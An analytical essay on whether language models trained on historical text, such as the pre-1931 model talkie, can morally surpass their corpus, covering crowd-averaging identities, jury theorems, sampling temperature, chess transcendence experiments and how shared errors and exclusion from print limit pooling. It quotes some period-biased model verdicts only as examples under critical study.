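# Aggregating a corpus versus surpassing it in language model moral judgment

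## What is the difference between exceeding an author and exceeding an era?

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text, called its corpus, and uses them to continue text that a user types in. People wrote the corpus, so a model's answer to a moral question draws on what people have written about right and wrong. Combining many writers' views can cancel out their separate mistakes, so a model may answer better than any one of them. This does not settle whether it can also answer better than all of them together on a question that most of them got wrong.

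The language model talkie illustrates the difference. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had talkie complete sentences on twelve moral subjects, so that present-day volunteers could try to guess its verdicts. Talkie called marriage between a man and a woman of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called both the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable". GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, gave the opposite verdict on ten of the twelve subjects. That count is little evidence about moral questions in general,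 since the researchers looked for contested subjects and took some of them from survey questions on which public opinion had moved the most.

The sentence about marriage may be exactly right as a continuation of English prose from before 1931, but most readers today would call it morally wrong. A more faithful model of the same books and newspapers would presumably still produce it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, reports something similar for antisemitism. Given the period phrase for "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This evidence is thin, because the prompt named the topic and a larger model given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw produced only a birth notice.

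### How a model arrives at a verdict

Models of this kind learn by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers (talkie has 13 billion) to make the token the author actually wrote slightly more probable. After billions of repetitions, the model's probabilities roughly match how its training texts tend to continue. Nobody marks passages as true or decent during training. Sentences defending a practice count the same as sentences attacking it, so the more common kind influences the model more.

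Software generates an answer by sampling, which means drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. Suppose a model gives 60% to "wrong" as its next word, 30% to "acceptable" and 10% to "unwise". At temperature 1, the words come up in those proportions. At any other temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T at 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as T approaches zero, the probability of "wrong" approaches 100%. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares low temperature to a vote of the crowd because it returns the answer with the most support.

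A single answer can therefore mislead readers about what a model has learned. Yakura and colleagues drew 25 completions for each subject at temperature 1, plus one that used the most probable token at every step, and gave priority to the most common verdict. The same verdicts recurred across completions, but with almost entirely different reasons. On spanking and on euthanasia the verdicts split two ways, so "justifiable" is only one of talkie's two common answers about spanking. Even a model trained only on old text carries some of the era's disagreements in its probabilities, and sampling at a low temperature hides them.

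Most people use models that have been through post-training, a further stage that shapes a model's answers through examples, ratings or written principles. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with question-and-answer pairs built from period etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a present-day model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate how well talkie's replies followed instructions, and they trained talkie towards the higher-scoring replies. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. A last round used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The developers concede that this process brings in modern habits. An earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after going through it.

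This matters for any claim about surpassing an era. If a post-trained talkie condemned something that its books approve of, the condemnation might come from the modern judge. The verdicts quoted above carry some of the same uncertainty, because Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie in their experiment as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another.

### Five achievements

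The claim that a model is morally better than the people it learned from could mean any of five things. In rising order:

1. It beats the average author, so that its answers are better than those of a typical contributor to the corpus.
2. It beats the best single author. Abreu and colleagues, following earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, call this transcendence: the model's average score on a set of test questions is higher than the score of every one of its sources.
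3. It matches the collective view, which is the position that most of the era's surviving text supports.
4. It gives a better view that only a minority of the corpus supports.
5. It reaches a better view that no author in the corpus stated.

A model can beat every author on average and still repeat every mistake that most of them shared. Suppose that, out of 100 moral questions, most of an era's surviving text is right about 90, and the best single author is right about 80. A model that gets 82 right has beaten every author. A model that always follows the majority gets 90 right, but it is wrong about the same 10 questions as its era. On those 10, it does worse than even an obscure pamphleteer who got one right.

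So neither of the first two achievements surpasses the era, and the third by definition only matches it. The fifth would clearly count if it ever happened, but it is very hard to establish, because someone would have to show that no author in the corpus said the same thing first, and talkie's corpus has 260 billion tokens.

The fourth achievement is the disputed one. Suppose that a few writers before 1931 defended interracial marriage, and that a model trained on the whole corpus gave the same answer. Most readers today would say the model improved on the collective view. A critic can reply that the writers surpassed their era and the model only repeated them. Both sides agree that the model went beyond the majority but not beyond the text, and they disagree about which of the two it should be compared with. If surpassing an era means reaching a better judgment than its collective view, the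 fourth achievement qualifies. If it means adding something the era had not thought of, only the fifth does.

A model would deserve credit for the fourth achievement if some process made it bring up minority views more often when they are better. One lucky answer isn't enough, because minorities in any era include cranks, and a model that gave minority opinions at random would repeat the cranks' opinions too.

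Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to transcend its sources, which correspond fairly well to items on this list. Independent errors can cancel out, which leads to the second achievement. A model can draw on whichever source has knowledge of the subject, which resembles the fourth. It can also combine pieces of knowledge that appear together in no single source, which resembles the fifth. Their experiments used invented facts about fictional people and places, and every question had a recorded correct answer. The parallel with morality is only structural, since no such record exists for the ethics of marriage or punishment.

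### Whose view is the collective view?

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that historical language models such as talkie capture the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have all shaped. On this view, talkie's output should not be treated as the opinion of people in 1930. The paper separates claims about texts, the wider discourse of a period and a population. Evidence for a claim about texts does not by itself support one about the population.

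In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian asked 70 instances of talkie for their profession, age and place of residence. The resulting personas, which give some idea of who wrote the corpus, were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. The historian also asked 100 instances what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. The "era" of this corpus is therefore a blend of many decades, centred well before its closing date.

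Further selection happens after publication. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, report Ahmad's argument that these models also depend on which archives survived, which were digitised and which languages dominate. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, collected texts from 1831 to 1930 to test how well models represent the past. They began with a random selection of books, but then had to search deliberately for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books printed in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

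Yakura and colleagues come closest to measuring how far the text diverges from the population. Eight of their twelve subjects came from old Gallup polls, and talkie's majority verdict fell on the same side as the oldest available poll on five of the eight. This is weak evidence in either direction, since coin tosses would match at least five of the eight polls more than a third of the time. Gallup's polling also began only in 1935, and some of the questions date from the 1950s and 1960s, so a mismatch might mean that public opinion changed between the text and the poll.

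The gap between the views in a corpus and those of the population affects how much credit a model deserves. Enslaved people already knew that slavery was wrong, but few of them could publish. If a model trained on slaveholders' books condemned slavery, it would exceed its corpus but only match what many people at the time believed. Conversely, if reformers publish more than their neighbours, the collective view in the corpus may be ahead of the population's, and a model can seem ahead of its time merely by matching its corpus.

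Underwood and colleagues also point out that people in 1876 disagreed with each other as much as people in 2026 do. One of their test questions asks how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official, was to the start of Western education in India. A commission of the colonial government wrote in 1882 that his advocacy had been decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had led the way, and that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's minute on education. A model that gave only the answer more common in the archive would leave out this disagreement.

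### Better by what standard?

Abreu and colleagues define transcendence using a reward function, a rule that scores every answer to every question. Without one, "higher than the best source" has no meaning. Moral comparisons need an equivalent, and there are four obvious candidates.

One standard for a better answer is readers' approval, which can be measured by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. This is quick and easy, but it makes "better" depend on the readers' values. Readers in 1930 might well have preferred talkie's verdict on marriage. A second standard is the considered judgment of experts, such as professional ethicists. They are harder to sway with good prose, but they also belong to an era and often disagree with one another. A third is later consensus, which can be used to grade answers about the past if we assume the later view is better.

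The remaining test is consistency and quality of argument, which people can apply without waiting to see how moral views change. Some volunteers in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups in ways that were inconsistent with it, and they challenged it. An attentive reader in 1930 could have made the same objection. However, consistency alone doesn't settle which of the two commitments should go, because a model could also remove the contradiction by giving up equality.

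The same answer can pass by one of these standards and fail by another. If a model trained on talkie's corpus had approved of interracial marriage, many readers in 1930 would probably have rated the answer poorly and experts at the time might have been divided, but later consensus would count it as a clear improvement. A claim that a model has surpassed its era is therefore incomplete without a stated standard.

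Philosophers would add that the role of these standards depends on what morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, a better answer is closer to the truth, and approval, expertise, consensus and good argument are fallible evidence of what is true. A later generation that revises an earlier one's moral views could therefore be just as mistaken.

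Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral facts, and they differ over what "better" can then mean. A relativist who judges moral claims by a society's own code will find it hard to make sense of surpassing an era, because the era's code is the standard. For a constructivist, the better answer may be the one people would accept after informed and consistent reflection, which makes the last of the four standards close to a definition of "better". An expressivist thinks "better" expresses the speaker's own approval, and so can still condemn the attitudes of 1930, though only from some moral standpoint. Realists and many anti-realists can therefore agree that talkie's verdict on marriage is worse than the one most people would give now, but they would disagree about what a model must get right to improve on ours.

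## How can a model that imitates many people outperform each of them?

A model trained to reproduce what people write can sometimes do better than the best of them, because errors in different directions cancel out when many judgments are combined. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of around 800 guesses at the weight of an ox. According to slides by the social scientist Scott Page, the average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0, so a typical guess missed by about 54 pounds. The squared error of their average was only 0.6, a miss of less than a pound. This can happen even when the guessers are not experts, provided they are wrong in different directions.

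### Averaging estimates

A short piece of algebra accounts for Galton's result. Call the right answer θ, the individual judgments s₁ to sₙ, and their mean c. Then:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the judgments. Each person's error is the difference between the mean judgment and the right answer, which is the same for everyone, plus the difference between that person's judgment and the mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The average individual squared error is therefore the crowd's squared error plus the variance. Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Machine-learning researchers credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994.

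Suppose four authors rate how wrong a practice is on a scale from 0 to 100, and stipulate that the right answer is 80.

| Author's rating | Squared error (distance from 80) | Squared distance from the mean (77.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 400 | 306.25 |
| 70 | 100 | 56.25 |
| 95 | 225 | 306.25 |
| 85 | 25 | 56.25 |
| Average | 187.5 | 181.25 |

The crowd's squared error is 187.5 − 181.25 = 6.25, so the mean misses by 2.5 points. The best author misses by 5 points, so in this example the mean is more accurate than every individual author.

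As *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains, the crowd always does at least as well as its average member because the spread can't be negative, but it isn't guaranteed to do as well as its best member. If we replace the author at 95 with one at 75, who is much closer to the truth, the average individual error falls to 137.5, but the mean drops to 72.5 and the crowd's error rises to 56.25, more than twice the best author's. The crowd does worse because the overestimate at 95 had offset the underestimates at 60 and 70.

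The identity does not prove that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate, though *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that people sometimes read it that way. If the author at 60 moves down to 55 and the author at 95 moves up to 100, the spread and the average individual error both grow by 100, so the crowd's error stays at 6.25. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the identity along with other theorems that people cite to show that diversity matters more than ability.

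Means are also sensitive to extreme answers. If the author at 60 had written 0, the mean would fall to 62.5, while the median, the midpoint of the ranked answers, would stay at 77.5. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) finds that the median, which Galton used, performs better overall than the mean.

A language model does neither of these things with its sources. A model trained on the four authors above would learn to give each of their ratings about a quarter of its probability, and sampling would return one of them. It would have no reason to answer 77.5, because none of the authors wrote it. The identity shows how errors cancel, but sampling from a model at a low temperature is closer to counting votes.

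### Counting votes

The basic result about votes is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet. It concerns a group choosing by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty, if we consider only odd sizes to avoid ties.

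If three authors are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such authors, the figure is about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most come up right.

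The assumption of equal ability matters if the aim is to beat the best author and not just the typical one, because voting beats the best author most easily when no author is much better than the rest. If one author is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right 74.4% of the time, so a reader would do better to follow the first author.

With more than two options, individual voters can be much less accurate. The encyclopedia describes a 2001 result by List and Goodin for plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. A large group of voters who are each right 20% of the time can be nearly infallible, provided that the other 80% of their votes are spread across many wrong options.

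### Why temperature matters

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, applied this reasoning to models that learn by imitation. They treat each source as a function that assigns, for every question x, a probability to every possible answer y. There are k sources, f₁ to fₖ. To generate each training example, the setup draws a question, picks a source at random and records an answer from it. A model that fits unlimited data of this kind perfectly learns the average of the sources:

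f̂(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

If R(f) stands for the average reward of f over the test questions, transcendence, as defined earlier, means that:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The right-hand side is the highest score that any one source gets on the whole test. A model that beats one source on history and another on law has transcended its sources only if its total score is higher than each of theirs.

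Their Proposition 1 shows that a model can never achieve transcendence if it samples from what it has learned without any change. Sampling from an average of sources amounts to picking a source at random and letting that source answer. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the best source's score. More data does not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

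By Proposition 2, the model scores higher than its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would do so by always giving its most probable answer. That answer is the winner of a vote in which each source divides one vote among the possible answers in proportion to its own probabilities. The model's learned average adds up the votes, and a temperature near zero makes the model choose the winner.

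Suppose two authors write about a practice, and the right verdict is "permitted". The first writes "forbidden" 60% of the time and "permitted" 40%. The second writes "required" 60% of the time and "permitted" 40%. A model that imitates both gives "forbidden" 30% of the time, "permitted" 40% and "required" 30%. At temperature 1 it is therefore right 40% of the time, as often as either author. By the temperature formula given earlier, it is right about 47% of the time at 0.5 and about 90% at 0.1, and this approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The model can outperform both authors because they usually err in opposite directions, and the right answer is the only one they share.

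Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence is also possible in two simpler cases. In the first, a single source gives the best answer most of the time and a random answer otherwise. Low temperature removes the random errors, so a model can outperform even the one person it imitates. In the second, the sources are specialists. Suppose there are ten, each always right on a different subject and guessing evenly among four answers on the other nine. On any of these subjects, the right answer gets the specialist's 10% plus a quarter of the remaining 90%, or 32.5% in total, while each wrong answer gets 22.5%. The specialist decides the vote because everyone else's guesses balance out. If the other nine all favoured the same wrong answer, that answer would win easily.

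Abreu and colleagues tested the voting mechanism with their invented facts. They gave each simulated source the true version of a fact with a fixed probability, and otherwise swapped in a random name of the same kind, such as one country for another. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million short paragraphs from these sources. When 100 sources each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of its sources, as Proposition 1 predicts. List and Goodin's result explains how the model could be so much more accurate than its sources at temperature zero. About 20 of the 100 sources give the true version of any given fact, while the other 80 are spread over many different falsehoods. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show that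 human authors make errors of this kind, because the researchers generated every error independently.

### The chess experiment

Using chess, Zhang and colleagues could study real human mistakes and score play objectively. They trained several small models, with 50 million parameters each, on games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The full collection holds about a billion games. Each game was a line of text listing the moves and the result, and the models learned to predict the next character. They did not receive the rules, a picture of the board or the strength of the players.

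The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The ratings use Glicko-2, a system that estimates players' strength from their results. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the best player in its training set, although another passage in the paper gives its rating as closer to 1450. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

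To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and compared its moves at temperature 0.001 with moves it might have made at temperature 1. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Their explanation is that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, more of them will choose the sensible move than any particular blunder.

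They blame the third model's failure on a lack of diversity in its training data. They say a player rated 1000 can be thought of as a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 can't be thought of as a noisy version of one rated 2000. Better players make fewer random slips for a vote to remove, and they presumably fall short of stronger players because they know less about the game. To support this explanation, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found that the moves were less varied when the cap was higher.

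This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measure leaves out much of the play. Diversity also changed together with the players' strength, so their effects are hard to separate. The models were all the same size and played without seeing a board, so models of this kind may struggle to get much past a rating of 1500 whatever games they learn from. Training on games from two sets of players with the same ratings but different amounts of diversity would be a better test.

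Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model could produce new solutions that a human expert could not.

They also tested several ordinary language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that the answers improved as the temperature fell. The benefit of low temperature therefore extends to prose, but the test doesn't show transcendence there because it did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from.

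### What has to be true of morality

Conitzer (2023), a computer scientist, applies the argument to morality in a set of lecture slides. He notes the worry that a system that learns from people's moral judgments will at best reach the current human level, and answers that it might still do better than any individual because voting would remove individual errors. For this argument to work, moral questions would have to resemble chess in several ways.

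The most obvious condition is that there have to be right answers. Moral judgments can't be checked against a result the way chess play can. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems, and report the objection that choices about values often have no correct answer. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises a similar objection to building moral systems from crowd-sourced judgments. It argues that morality is not an empirical question like the weight of an ox, and that treating the average view as correct simply endorses the majority or the status quo.

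The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that jury theorems do not require moral realism. The right answer can come from a standard that people have constructed, as long as that standard is fixed before the vote and does not depend on how the vote is taken. The vote itself can't define the right answer, because the crowd would then be right by definition and the claim that it had improved on its members would be empty. The arithmetic can't define it either. If the right answer in the first example had been 20 instead of 80, the identity would still hold, and the author at 60 would beat the crowd.

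For pooling to help, moral mistakes also have to be at least partly individual, and some plausibly are. A landlord may be too accepting of evictions and a tenant too critical of them, each out of self-interest, and a vote or an average could correct for both. Pooling more opinions would not remove mistakes that most of an era's authors share. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of how people revise their moral views after seeing what others think, adds that even independent and diverse opinions do not by themselves establish that the combined moral judgment is correct.

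A more practical problem is counting the votes when the same moral verdict can be worded in many ways. Standard chess notation avoids this by giving each move one name, so all the votes for a move are counted together. Suppose 60% of authors condemn a practice, split equally between "wrong", "wicked" and "shameful", while the other 40% all call it "acceptable". A model that always picks its most probable next word will answer "acceptable", although most of its sources disagree. Sampling at a low temperature therefore favors the most common wording, which may not express the most common view. Grouping many sampled answers by their verdict, as Yakura and colleagues did with talkie, avoids the problem, but few people use a model that way.

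The proofs also assume that every source answers every question and counts equally. In a corpus, prolific authors count for more, and most authors never wrote about a given question. Chess has a mild form of this problem, because almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model learns to represent similar positions in similar ways, so it can apply what players did in one position to another. A model making moral judgments would have to determine which passages bear on which question. Whether a defence of beating apprentices should count as a vote on spanking children is itself a moral question, and there are no rules like those of chess to settle it.

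Finally, moral judgments depend on each other, and majority voting can make them inconsistent. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* treats this as a general problem for groups that judge several linked issues. Suppose three authors consider three claims: that fish feel pain, that angling for sport is wrong if they do, and that angling for sport is wrong.

| | Fish feel pain | If they do, angling is wrong | Angling is wrong |
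|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author B | Yes | No | No |
| Author C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that gave the most popular answer to each question would contradict itself, though none of its sources did. The group could keep the premises and accept that angling is wrong, or keep its verdict on angling and give up a premise. According to the encyclopedia, which option is more likely to be right about the conclusion depends roughly on whether people are better at judging the premises or the conclusion. It isn't possible to tell from the votes alone which they judge better.

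## Why does pooling fail when an era shares the same moral mistake?

Averaging removes the part of people's errors that varies from person to person, but not the part they have in common. In the earlier example, four authors rated how wrong a practice is on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose they belong to a society that approves of the practice, and each rates it 50 points lower as a result, though the right answer is still 80.

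| Author's rating | Squared error (distance from 80) | Squared distance from the mean (27.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,900 | 306.25 |
| 20 | 3,600 | 56.25 |
| 45 | 1,225 | 306.25 |
| 35 | 2,025 | 56.25 |
| Average | 2,937.5 | 181.25 |

The crowd's squared error is now 2,937.5 − 181.25 = 2,756.25, so the mean is off by 52.5 points, while the best author is off by only 35. The crowd still beats the average author, as it always must. But averaging now removes only about 6% of the average squared error, down from about 97% before the shift, even though the authors disagree with each other exactly as much as before.

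Adding thousands of authors whose ratings scatter around the same point would not help, because the mean would still settle near 27.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats averaging as a jury theorem, in which the mean of many independent estimates approaches the truth if the estimates are correct on average. It calls this condition both essential and suspicious. Authors can argue vigorously about how bad a practice is while all underrating it, so a reader could not detect the shift from the amount of disagreement, which is the same in both examples.

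### When the majority is wrong

The jury theorem also implies that pooling makes judgments worse when each author is wrong more often than right. If three independent authors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. With 101 such authors, the figure falls to about 2%, compared with 98% if each were right 60% of the time. Choosing one of the 40% authors at random would therefore be far more accurate than following the majority of all 101.

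The theorem does not guarantee that people are right more often than not. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that an arbitrarily chosen sequence of independent voters will almost surely fail to satisfy the theorem's conclusion, unless the voting rule gives more weight to competent voters. Real voters are not chosen arbitrarily, so this isn't evidence that actual crowds are incompetent, but it does mean that competence has to be established case by case.

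Competence can also vary from question to question, which is one way an era could be right about 90 moral questions out of 100, as in the earlier example. Suppose its authors judge independently, with a 70% chance of being right on each of those 90 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 10. The average author gets 65 right, including two of the 10. The majority of a very large group gets all of the 90 right and none of the 10. The vote discards the minority answer on every question, which removes the mistakes on the 90 but also the correct answers on the 10.

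The encyclopedia describes a version of the jury theorem that allows for this. Larger groups still do better overall, but their accuracy approaches an upper limit set by how often their shared circumstances, such as the available evidence, point towards the truth.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote did worse than the best model because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Low temperature worked well on invented facts because the simulated sources' errors were scattered. But Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't always help.

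### How many independent voices does an era have?

Real errors are usually partly shared and partly individual. The correlation r measures the mixture. It is 0 if two authors' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together by the same amount. Suppose n authors judge many questions, each author's errors average zero over all the questions and have variance v, and every pair of authors has correlation r. The variance of their mean error adds up n individual variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, and divides the total by n²:

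variance of the mean = [nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent authors, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes. At r = 0.1, 10 authors count for 5.3 independent ones, 100 count for 9.2 and 1,000 count for 9.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that the effective number can never exceed 1/r when r is positive, so at r = 0.1 no number of authors counts for more than 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. By this measure, the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) counted for about two independent ones.

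The ceiling exists because each author's error has a shared part, with variance rv, and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)v. Averaging n authors divides the variance of the individual part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged. With r at 0.1, the mean's expected squared error never falls below a tenth of a single author's, so the typical error shrinks by at most about two-thirds, however many authors are included.

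Even this may be too optimistic about morality, because the formula assumes that an era's shared errors point in different directions on different questions. It leaves out any constant bias, such as a tendency among authors to undervalue outsiders. It's also hard to estimate r for moral writing, because that would require an agreed list of right answers.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number also doesn't determine how often a majority vote will be right. Suppose all authors give the same verdict on 10% of questions and judge independently on the rest, and that the shared verdicts and the independent judgments are each right 60% of the time. The correlation between authors is 0.1. The majority of a very large crowd is right on 60% of the questions with a shared verdict and almost all of the others, or about 96% overall.

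Now suppose the authors share a source, such as a famous book, that is also right 60% of the time. On every question, each author copies it with a probability of about 32% and otherwise judges independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that the correlation in this model is the square of the probability of copying, so it is again 0.1. When the book is right, about 73% of authors are right. When it is wrong, only 41% are, so the majority is wrong too. The majority of a very large crowd is therefore right 60% of the time, no more often than one author. If the authors copied the book less than a sixth of the time, the majority would be right even when the book was wrong.

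These two crowds have the same individual ability and correlation, but one is right 96% of the time and the other 60%. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) review the research on jury theorems with dependent votes and credit Kaniovski with the general point that ability and pairwise correlation do not determine a majority's accuracy. How well pooling works for an era depends on whether its writers occasionally all go wrong together or rely on the same few sources about everything.

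### What low temperature does to dissent

Suppose 70% of a model's probability goes to "acceptable" and 30% to "wrong", and that "wrong" is the better answer. By the temperature formula given earlier, T = 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power. That gives 0.2401 and 0.0081, or about 97% and 3% after rescaling. The model now answers "wrong" about once in 30 replies instead of about once in three, and at T = 0.1 it does so about once in 4,800.

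Smaller minorities disappear faster. A 10% minority falls to about 0.015% at T = 0.25, or one reply in more than 6,500.

The same operation that improved the chess models makes the model worse on a moral question that most authors got wrong. No setting is best for every question, and choosing the right one for a particular question would require knowing whether the majority was right about it.

### Where shared moral mistakes come from

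People can make the same mistake without influencing each other. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, language and concepts among the common causes that make judgments correlate. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the facts of the case to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In practice, jurors also share a body of evidence, and if it misleads one juror, it will tend to mislead the others.

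Slavery in the United States illustrates several such causes, one of which is common interest. Planters, merchants, bankers, mill owners and people who bought cheap cotton all benefited from slavery. Conflicting interests can offset each other in a vote, but most of the people with the strongest interest in ending slavery could not vote and had no publisher.

Another cause is a shared false belief about the facts. Many defenders of slavery claimed that Black people were unfit for freedom. Writers who accepted this claim could reason carefully and independently and still reach the same wrong conclusion, because they started from the same false premise.

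Censorship and exclusion from print affect which opinions survive, regardless of what people think. In 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write. Some people who escaped slavery published, most famously Frederick Douglass, but they were a tiny fraction of those who could have testified.

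A corpus can misrepresent what a community believes when some of its members can't publish. In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 40 are enslaved. All 40 think slavery is wrong, and so do 20 of the 60 free people, so a 60% majority rightly opposes it. If only free people can publish, and they all publish equally, opposition makes up only a third of the corpus, because most of the people who can publish share the mistake. A model that learned these proportions and sampled at a temperature of 0.25 would produce answers opposing slavery only about 6% of the time.

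The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), similarly argues in *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism ?* that slavery was never generally accepted at any time in modern history. He says the theologian Jonathan Edwards, for instance, defended it only because other people condemned it. He adds that the thoughts of enslaved people have been almost completely suppressed, but that they expressed them in revolts whenever they could. This is a short opinion piece, and "generally accepted" is too vague to test easily. But if he's right about Edwards, a published defence of slavery is also evidence of opposition to it. A model that learns from the frequency of sentences would treat the defence only as support. Revolts would enter its corpus mainly through the accounts of literate people, many of whom feared the revolts.

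The way opinions spread also affects how accurate a majority is. Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters who had no information of their own and repeatedly copied or opposed the people around them, some of whom never changed their minds. Majorities were less accurate when a few people had very many connections than when people dealt mostly with their neighbours, because the well-connected people made everyone's errors more alike. The simulation leaves out reasons and evidence, so it is at most an analogy for a literary culture. By that analogy, a thousand articles by writers who all follow the same few newspapers contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgments.

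### Limits of the argument

None of this arithmetic identifies the right answer, so a defender of slavery in 1850 could have accepted all of it and still concluded that the abolitionists were wrong. It shows only that counting an era's opinions will not correct a moral mistake the era shares.

An era can, however, be judged by a standard from its own time. Quiggin says that the slaveholders who signed the Declaration of Independence "stand condemned by their own words". Anyone who read the Declaration in 1776 could have made that criticism.

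The argument also treats each question in isolation, but an era can be right about the premises and still get the conclusion wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 authors accept that enslaved people suffer as much as free people would, and 70 accept that slavery is wrong if they do. If only 40 accept both claims, and nobody condemns slavery on other grounds, then 60 reject the conclusion even though a majority accepts each premise, as in the angling example. Voting on the two premises and then inferring the conclusion would give the right answer, even though a direct vote on slavery would not. Pooling can therefore go beyond an era's verdict on a question if the era was right about the premises and something draws the inference. It can't help if most authors also share a false premise, as many defenders of slavery did.

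A corpus that covers several centuries or cultures may contain less shared error than one period's text. If it combines five traditions of equal size, with a correlation of 0.1 within each and none between them, the effective number of voices can approach 50, compared with 10 for a single tradition. Braha and de Aguiar also report Pivato's result that large groups can remain reliable if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows, for instance because people mainly influence those near them.

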